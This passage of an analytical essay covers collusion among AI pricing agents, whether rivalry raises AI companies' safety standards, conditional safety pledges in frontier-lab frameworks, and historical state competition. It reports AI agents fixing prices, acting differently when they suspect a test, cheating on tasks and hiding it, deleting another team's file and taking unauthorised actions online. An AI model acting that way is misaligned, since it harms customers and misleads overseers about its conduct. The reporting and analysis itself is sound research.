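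An agent may behave well in the simulation partly because it suspects it is being tested. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from the paper about it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and treated customer complaints as test questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed bulk discounts and finished twelfth. Suspicion could also make an agent more ruthless, if it concludes that no real customer will suffer.

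Real trade would provide more conclusive evidence. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. So far they have had too few customers to show much about how they treat them. For example, one business, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503.

### Collusion beyond vending machines

Language models have also fixed prices in a simpler market. A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes eight-round auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all of them language models. All the agents could send messages, and every model tested used them to negotiate and enforce minimum prices. The post's results therefore don't show how the same models would behave without messages.

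Agents may not need to communicate to keep prices high. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that even simple pricing algorithms can make things more expensive. The vending machines illustrate one way this might happen. Suppose each machine's software matches any price cut within seconds. If Sol cuts its price from $2.15 to $2.14, the others follow before it wins any extra customers, and its daily profit falls from $19.50 to $19.20. No machine then gains by cutting its price, even though the machines have made no agreement and exchanged no messages. This would be difficult to prosecute as a conspiracy, and a ban on messages between agents would not prevent it.

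Fast detection helps AI firms stop racing in Fudenberg and Koh's models, but in these experiments it helps sellers stop competing, at their customers' expense. Millidge's conditions for cooperation, such as long memories, good communication and the power to punish cheats, would also strengthen a cartel. Sol's betrayal saved buyers only a cent a bottle, but a cartel whose members can't trust one another is likely to end in a price war, which would save buyers 55 cents a bottle. If AIs could inspect each other's code and prove that they would keep their promises, buyers would no longer be protected by this distrust.

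So an agreement that frees competitors from a trap may help or harm everyone else, depending on what they were competing over. When AI firms compete by skipping safety tests, the public shares the risk, so an agreement to test properly would benefit both the firms and the public. When firms compete by cutting prices, customers benefit and would lose if an agreement ended the competition. A single agreement can have both effects, for instance if firms that promise to slow down together also face less pressure to lower their prices. Critics have raised this problem about agreements among AI companies.

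## Whether rivalry has raised safety standards at AI companies

If being safer helped AI companies win customers, staff or political support, they could escape a race to the bottom without an agreement. A company with high standards would then push its rivals to raise theirs, in a race to the top. Anthropic has built its strategy on this idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a careful company can lower the risk from its competitors' models as well as its own. He says it should do this by showing that responsible practices are feasible and letting market pressure spread them, rather than by building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

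The pressure could work in several ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Mechanism | What one would observe if it worked |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Rivals adopt a practice soon after one company publishes it, before any government asks them to |
| Competition for staff | Companies adopt the practices that recruits give as their reason for going elsewhere |
| Customers | Of two equally capable models at the same price, the more reliable one gains customers |
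| Regulation | Laws require what the best company already does, and slower companies then comply |
| Exposure of faults | A company fixes a fault after a rival or an outside tester reveals it |

The evidence about competition for staff comes mainly from Amodei's recollections. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Outsiders can't check this without hiring records, and a company may become interested in a practice without adopting it. The pressure also has limits. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which has built advanced models anyway.

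### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In these frameworks, companies state which dangers they test for and what they will do when they find them. Anthropic (2026) says in a review of the policy's effects that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that had done so by early 2026.

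In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach objects that companies may have similar frameworks because they faced the same regulatory pressure, not because they imitated Anthropic. The publication dates help to separate the two explanations. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, when no law or international pledge required one, although Britain had asked leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit that November. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, days before sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published theirs that February.

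*Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did, which is slow for a race. The timing also suggests that Meta was meeting a deadline. Imitation explains OpenAI's framework better than it explains Meta's.

The Seoul promise had no penalty for companies that broke it. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) both signed it, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging them to publish full safety frameworks.

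California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, through its code of practice, have since begun to require such frameworks from the most advanced developers. According to Williams and Freund, the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. As the legal deadlines approached, five companies, including Meta and xAI, published fuller versions. This sequence is the best evidence for any of the mechanisms. Legislators could see from the voluntary policies that the practice was feasible, and the laws then put pressure on companies that had been slow to copy it.

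But a company required to publish a framework can still promise very little in it. The Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. Imitation may also lower standards. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, some of them citing competitors.

### When strict rules spread

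Research on trade helps explain when one government's rules raise standards elsewhere. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel describes what he calls the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers built cars that met them because they did not want to lose such a large market. Congress later raised the national standards to California's level.

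In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that a strict rule spreads beyond its own market only if companies find it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere than to make separate versions for different markets. Safety frameworks meet this condition easily, because anyone in the world can read a document that a company publishes for California. Models meet it less well, as when Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold a new Llama model from the European Union because the rules were unclear, while releasing it elsewhere.

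The California effect is also stronger for products than for the way companies make them. A government can keep a dirty car off its roads more easily than it can inspect a foreign factory. Many AI dangers arise before a model goes on sale, while the company is training it or using it internally. Rules that apply only when a company sells a model therefore give governments little control over these stages.

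Customers can spread a standard even when no law requires it. The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski found in 2006 that firms were more likely to adopt ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management, if it was common in the countries that bought their exports. Large customers can also press companies to loosen their standards. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract as a result. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military use.

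### Research, documentation and outside testing

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network, spread between rivals without a government deadline. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei has long shared Anthropic's work on it openly. In May 2024, Anthropic used a technique called a sparse autoencoder to pick out millions of concepts inside one of its models. Within three months, OpenAI had published similar work and Google DeepMind had released tools based on the technique. This is only weak evidence of competitive pressure, because academics were already using the technique and scientists in every field copy useful methods.

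Several companies have led the way in documenting AI models. In 2018, Google researchers proposed "model cards", short reports on a model's uses and test results. OpenAI published a much longer report with GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic now publishes both the principles that guide its models' behaviour and the standing instructions it gives them. But competition to release models can also weaken documentation. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

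Governments did much to establish outside testing. In a 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei described an agreement for the American and British AI safety institutes to test whether Anthropic's models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies may now be competing on outside testing. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute placed OpenAI ahead of Anthropic for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI worked with a wider range of outside testers.

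In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also published tests of each other's models, which found faults in both companies' models. But each company had agreed to the tests, so they show what rivals can learn about each other when they cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and called on governments to require the same of its rivals.

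### How far apart the companies are

If the leaders were raising safety standards across the industry, the companies behind them should be catching up. The table shows the Future of Life Institute's overall grades. The 2024 grades come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post.

| Company | 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
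| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C or C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D+ or lower | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D− | D− |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| DeepSeek | not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F |

The 2026 report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The top three companies and Meta have improved since 2024, while Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have slipped since December 2025. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) had already reported that the top performers were widening their lead. This pattern would make sense if companies respond mainly to close rivals for the same staff and customers.

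The grades are not precise enough to prove that rivalry has raised safety standards. The institute, which also campaigns for limits on AI, changed some of its questions between editions. It relies mostly on what companies disclose, and acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or discloses too little about them.

The grades for separate subjects support the objection that companies copy only the easy parts of safety. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans to control highly advanced AI. On the same two subjects, OpenAI received a B− and a D+, and Google DeepMind received a B− and a D. Publishing a report is much easier than slowing a product or protecting a model from foreign spies. But part of the gap may exist because nobody yet knows how to control highly advanced AI.

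At least one expensive safety practice has spread. Anthropic says that some other companies have adopted filters like its own, which block help with biological weapons. An early version of Anthropic's filters added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run a model. A single company could afford this, but Anthropic doubts that any company could meet the strictest security standards alone.

Tests of the models themselves show larger differences. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up shared storage and deleted a file another team was still using. The next table combines results from the tracker with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та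 Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven of the twenty places. The difference between their best models may not mean much, because each score is an average over 25 scenarios, and a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4 per cent. The much higher rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash must come from many scenarios. Google DeepMind's results also vary so widely that a customer should check the particular model rather than rely on the company's name.

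A good ranking doesn't mean a model is safe. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated when Britain's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

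### Whether buyers reward safety

Customers can punish faults they notice. In April 2025, many users complained that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI's chief executive promised quick fixes, and the company withdrew the update within days. But customers had also helped cause the problem, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on their ratings of its answers. As in *Moloch's Bargain*, training for approval had made a model less honest.

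Anthropic's commercial success is harder to interpret. The company has the highest overall safety grade, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes it as winning the AI race, with two consecutive profitable quarters. But customers may prefer Claude because it is good at their work rather than for its safety. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that Claude topped Apple's download chart after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands. This suggests that some people reward a public stand on principle, which is easier to see than careful testing. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, so such choices evidently do not always bring commercial gains.

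Researchers could use Gray Swan's results for a better test by checking whether business customers move towards models that cheat less, after accounting for price and ability. They would expect the strongest response to faults that harm the customer, such as an agent that fakes its work. The tracker also measures dangers to other people. Attackers seeking help with biological weapons had a 2.9 per cent chance per attempt of getting past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2 per cent chance with Gemini 4 Neon. Most businesses have little commercial reason to choose a model on that basis.

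Better information would not fully solve this problem. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion, for an expected harm of $100 million a year. A business that would lose $1 million in the disaster expects to lose only $100 a year, and switching to a safer model would save it almost none of that, because everyone else would keep using the dangerous one. Legal liability would lead developers to include more of the harm in their prices, but no developer could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

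### Whether a careful company speeds up the race

A company that sets a good example on safety is also another competitor. One participant in the online discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* worried that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that seemed to care most about safety, were speeding up progress by racing each other.

In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, if no team knows any team's capability, *μ* is 1.5 and *e* is 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.75 and three choose 0.5. Adding a third team therefore doubles the risk of disaster from 25 to 50 per cent. If the third team set a safety example for the others, that example would have to halve the risk just to offset the team's arrival. The model leaves out imitation, so we can't use it to judge whether that would happen.

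Amodei writes that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, he defends building and studying powerful systems as necessary for finding out how dangerous AI is. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November set off a commercial race anyway. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's absence would have prevented the race, but we still don't know how much more slowly the other companies would have moved without Anthropic as a rival.

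## Safety promises that depend on what competitors do

A company that wants to be careful has to decide what it will do if its rivals are not. Several AI companies have written an answer into their safety frameworks. Anthropic has changed its answer the most. It used to promise to pause, with a narrow exception, and now makes promises that depend largely on what others do.

### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

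The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed capability levels and the safeguards each required. If a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready, the company would pause training or delay release. The exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic broadened this exception in the second version of its policy. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

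Anthropic previously started from strict safeguards and could loosen them if rivals were careless. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, it starts from weaker safeguards and tightens them if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others, such as keeping its existing filters against help with biological weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop government hackers from stealing a model. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

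Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes this remark.

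Whether a pause by one lab would make the world less safe depends on how much less careful the remaining developers are. In Gan's race model, restraint by a single lab lowers the risk somewhat. But the model assumes identical labs, so it leaves out the harm Anthropic fears, which is that a careless lab would take the lead if a careful one held back.

### The conditions in Appendix A

In an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", Anthropic describes three scenarios.

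| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
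| General upleveling | One competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay anything |

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race against a single careless rival, the situation where the two firms in the opening example get stuck. The promises also don't apply when the evidence is uncertain, because Anthropic has to wait only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence.

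The second scenario, in which every rival shows that it is careful, also becomes less likely as the number of rivals grows. If each rival independently has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is 51 per cent with three rivals and 33 per cent with five. In the first scenario, keeping the promise shrinks Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic stops when it is six months ahead, rivals that keep up their speed will catch up in six months, and the promise will lapse before then.

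### What later versions changed

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 without changing the wording of the three scenarios. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company might also pause in other circumstances, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This answers the charge that Anthropic had ruled out pausing on its own, but it doesn't commit the company to pausing in those circumstances.

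The same version changed the meaning of "highly capable", on which the first two scenarios depend. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Since April, the test has been met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because of automated research. If more computing power and better algorithms would normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, at double speed they would make it 81 times as effective.

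Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, made the second finding harder to reach. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research. If AI speeds up research but other sources of progress decline enough to keep the overall pace the same, the threshold is not met. Anthropic explains that it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proven hard to define. The stricter definition also postpones when Anthropic might have to delay under the first two scenarios.

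That moment may have come. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" and that the latest dated entry on its policy page was an August risk report, so version 3.4 was apparently still in force.

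Meeting the threshold satisfies only part of either condition. Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no rival was close, or strong evidence that every close rival was careful. The first would be hard to find while OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar strength, and the second would require knowing far more about rivals' safeguards than companies usually tell one another.

In June, Anthropic warned that slowing down alone could backfire, as The Irish Times reported in *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). It still postponed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay and that more than 100 technical employees moved to safety-related projects. The company also introduced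 a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes wait without a matching promise from its rivals, although the delay came amid calls for all of these companies to slow down.

### Clauses at other companies

The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

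These limits are stricter than those in Anthropic's second version, but they still allow standards to fall. A company that only has to be more careful than the rival it is responding to can lower its standards a lot if that rival is very careless. Judging each adjustment separately is also risky. If five companies in turn each add 5 per cent to the existing risk and consider that too little to matter, the total risk rises by about 28 per cent.

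Google DeepMind's condition was broader and vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It did not specify what would trigger a change or commit to a minimum level of safeguards.

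Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model's danger depended on whether it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival's published model already gave attackers the same help, Meta's model would not uniquely enable the catastrophe, and the rival's carelessness would lower the standard without Meta having to invoke an exception.

### Broken promises and honest conditions

These clauses can be read as putting a race to the bottom in writing, because each company reserves the right to take less care if another has done so, and each can point to the others' clauses as proof that restraint is hopeless. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's revision will make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety and will embolden those who want to press ahead regardless.

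Mowshowitz's main complaint is about trust. Critics had asked when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had replied that the conditions were very clear. Oliver Habryka, one of those critics, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. People decided where to work and whom to support partly on that basis. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supports the new version but concedes that the company and its staff had made the old promises sound much firmer than they were, and calls this poor judgement.

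The damage could extend beyond Anthropic's reputation. A company that has withdrawn one promise to pause will find it harder to make others believe the next. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of stopping, firms race until disaster strikes if they strongly suspect that their rivals will never stop. Amodei, for example, writes in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He attaches no condition about rivals, but readers who remember the first policy may discount the statement.

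Williams and Freund initially disliked the revision but came to view it more favourably. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have left it behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and used the exception later, which would have given it a reason to pretend that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they consider the best option. Mowshowitz agrees that it is better to admit the problem early than to break the promise on the day of a release.

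They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic's declaration in November fits this argument, because by then the admission no longer forced it to stop. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things.

A conditional promise can influence rivals more than an unconditional one. Suppose firm B in the opening example could bind itself to copy whatever firm A does. Going fast would then earn A 3 instead of 8, and being careful would earn it 6, so A would be careful. If B instead promised to be careful unconditionally, A could still earn 8 by going fast. The conditional promise works only if A believes B and B can see what A is doing. If both firms wait for strong evidence that the other is careful, both can stay fast without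 breaking their promises. Anthropic's second scenario has this weakness because it does not require the company to move first.

Mowshowitz has promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's six-week delay in releasing its next model is probably too short to count, and investors did not treat it as a sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news.

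### Whether rivalry was the cause

Anthropic's explanation is weak evidence that competition caused the revision, because a company that simply wanted fewer constraints could give the same reason. Some of its other reasons would apply even without rivals. Staff found it hard to define dangerous capabilities years in advance, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, says no one can currently achieve the highest level of security. Thomas recalls discussions of something like version 3 as early as January 2025.

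In an earlier change, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, eight days before activating its stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It said the dangers in question did not require such protection, and it did not mention competitors. This also shows that a company can loosen a standard as a deadline approaches without blaming a rival.

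It is also unclear whether the revision reduced actual safety work. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months early. But the revision did drop an important documentation requirement. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It no longer promises to do so, though its risk reports may cover some of the same ground.

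Regular figures on how companies divide their computing power between safety and capability research would be more informative than any policy. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed publishing how it allocates computing power. A first snapshot cannot reveal a decline in safety's share, but a series could, especially if rivals published one too.

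### Shortened testing

The time a company spends testing a model before release is more direct evidence of its conduct. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week, and that employees had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It had presented the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that rivalry played a part.

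The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3, whereas testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to keep a competitive edge. OpenAI attributed the faster pace to automated tests, which is partly reasonable, since software can run in a day what once took people weeks. But automation helps least with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for, and one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

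OpenAI published its competitor clause within days of that report. The clause covers the safeguards a dangerous model must have, but not how long a company must test for dangerous capabilities. A company under pressure could therefore shorten its tests, miss a dangerous capability and never have to invoke the exception.

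## How rivalry between states has shaped the treatment of citizens

States have competed for thousands of years, whereas AI companies have published safety policies only since 2023, too recently to show the effects of long rivalry. A ruler who needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep people healthy and loyal, and people can bargain by threatening to withhold their labor, taxes or military service. If this is right, competition between states protects citizens as long as they make the state stronger, but hurts them when the state can gain that strength more efficiently by other means.

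Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024) that states cannot freely choose how to organise themselves, because they have to survive alongside their rivals. They also argue that new technology changes which kinds of state survive.

### Bronze and iron

Bronze made excellent weapons, but it was so scarce that rulers could equip only a small elite, who fought from chariots. This elite dominated the battlefield, and power became more centralised. Iron ore is common, so once smiths could work it, states could arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariot elite, and power spread out. Economic inequality also fell, according to The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine that summarises both cases.

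The invented scores below show how a useful technology can leave people worse off. In this example, a state survives only if it is at least 90 per cent as strong as the strongest kind of state.

| Kind of state | Before bronze | With bronze | With iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small elite fights and rules | Strength 8, welfare 3 | Strength 15, welfare 4 | Strength 16, welfare 4 |
| Ordinary people fight and share power | Strength 10, welfare 6 | Strength 12, welfare 7 | Strength 20, welfare 8 |

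Bronze makes both power-sharing and elite-ruled states stronger and better to live in. But power-sharing states now fall below the survival cutoff of 13.5, so only elite-ruled states remain and people's welfare drops from 6 to 4. With iron, power-sharing states become the stronger kind, and welfare rises to 8.

The historian Robert Drews argued in 1993 that infantry began to beat chariots around 1200 BC, when most weapons were still bronze, so new tactics, rather than iron, may explain some of the infantry's success. Mass armies did not guarantee decent treatment. Athens gave political rights to the poor citizens who rowed its warships, while enslaved people mined the silver that paid for the ships.

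MacInnes presented the argument at a workshop in July 2025. According to the notes in Schaeffer (2025), *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, its two premises are that a society's institutions affect how well its people live and that they affect how well the society competes. Competition therefore selects among institutions, and when it is strong enough, a seemingly harmless technology can reduce welfare by giving an advantage to institutions that limit welfare. Schaeffer could not tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The two premises are hard to deny, so the argument depends mostly on how often competition is strong enough.

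### How strong the pressure is

Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that technology only creates options, and that military and economic competition forces people to take them. His main example is Japan, where the Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms and kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries. They could do this because the sea protected Japan from invasion. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steam-powered warships and demanded trade. Within fifteen years the regime had fallen, and its successors set out to learn everything they could from the West.

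Japanese gunsmiths continued to make old-fashioned matchlocks, so Dafoe exaggerates when he says that Japan lost the technology of firearms altogether. But Japan did ignore foreign military progress until foreigners forced it to stop. The effect on ordinary people was mixed. The new government set up elementary schools for all children and abolished the privileges of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class. It also conscripted peasants, some of whom rioted.

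The number of competitors may matter as much as distance. At the same workshop, Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI replied to MacInnes using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones become more common. According to *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, published by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Patell concluded that citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

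A simple calculation, separate from Patell's model, suggests why the number of states could matter. Suppose that each state treats its citizens well for as long as the others do, like the careful firms in the repeated game. Suppose also that each state has a 5 per cent chance of getting a ruler who will squeeze the population to pay for weapons whatever other states do, and that one such ruler makes all the others follow. The chance that no state gets such a ruler is 90 per cent with two states and 36 per cent with twenty.

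Patell's result could apply to AI if the United States and China remain far ahead of everyone else. But states may never reach an equilibrium that protects citizens, even if one exists. In 1952, the US Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial segregation was damaging the country's reputation abroad, so Cold War rivalry with the Soviet Union gave the government a reason to treat black citizens better. The rivalry did not stop the Soviet Union from imprisoning dissidents.

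### Whether war selects among states

In the best-known account of how war shaped European states, the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers had to build tax offices and bureaucracies to pay for their wars, and that those who failed risked losing their territory. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, explains why territorial states outlasted leagues of trading cities and independent city-states. Territorial rulers could standardise weights and measures, which helped the economy and therefore the army. They also had an advantage in diplomacy because other states could recognise their borders and hold a single ruler to an agreement.

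*The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016) finds that small European states continued to thrive between 1100 and 1790, though they should have disappeared quickly if war had selected strictly for large ones. It attributes the difference between fragmented regions and regions with large states to economic development and the growth of towns, rather than to changes in warfare. War did help the great powers expand, both before and after the French Revolution, but conquest was not the only process involved. Selection among states therefore looks much weaker than selection among Alexander's rats, and a badly adapted state could last for centuries.

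*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* also questions Tilly's mechanism. It argues that leaders try to extract as much as they can from their people regardless of how much competition they face from other states, because they also have rivals at home. If so, peace between states would help citizens less than Tilly's account implies.

*Creative Destruction in the European State System* (Schönholzer and Weese, 2022) provides the best evidence that competition between states benefited ordinary people. It studies European cities that passed from one state to another between 1000 and 1850, using borders from a historical atlas with ten maps for every year, as Schönholzer explains in Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state*. The cities lost many inhabitants at first but later made lasting population gains under their new rulers. Those that changed hands in wartime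 suffered more at first and recovered faster. Over the centuries, cities also tended to end up in states where cities grew better.

A growing city probably offers people something worth moving for, but its population is a poor measure of their rights. It also doesn't show whether those who died would have thought the benefits justified the harm. Even if competition improved government in the long run, people who lived through a change of ruler could suffer while only their grandchildren benefited.

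Rivalry can change states without conquest, because they can copy their rivals out of fear, as Japan did. *Technological Change and the International System* covers two hundred years and finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. Leaders who worry about attack or coercion are more willing to back policies that speed adoption. A multipolar world may therefore leave governments less time to consider whether they want AI to replace their officials and soldiers.

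### Needed but coerced

States and employers have often mistreated people whose work they needed. *Forging A New AGI Social Contract* describes a centuries-old bargain in which people exchange labour for income, security and a stake in the economy. A commenter on the essay objects that this history leaves out slavery, indentured servitude and violence against trade unions.

Scarce labour can lead to opposite results, as it did after the Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century. In England, wages rose and serfdom declined as workers found better terms elsewhere. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later stopped peasants from leaving the land. The shortage gave workers bargaining power only where they could refuse to work or go somewhere else.

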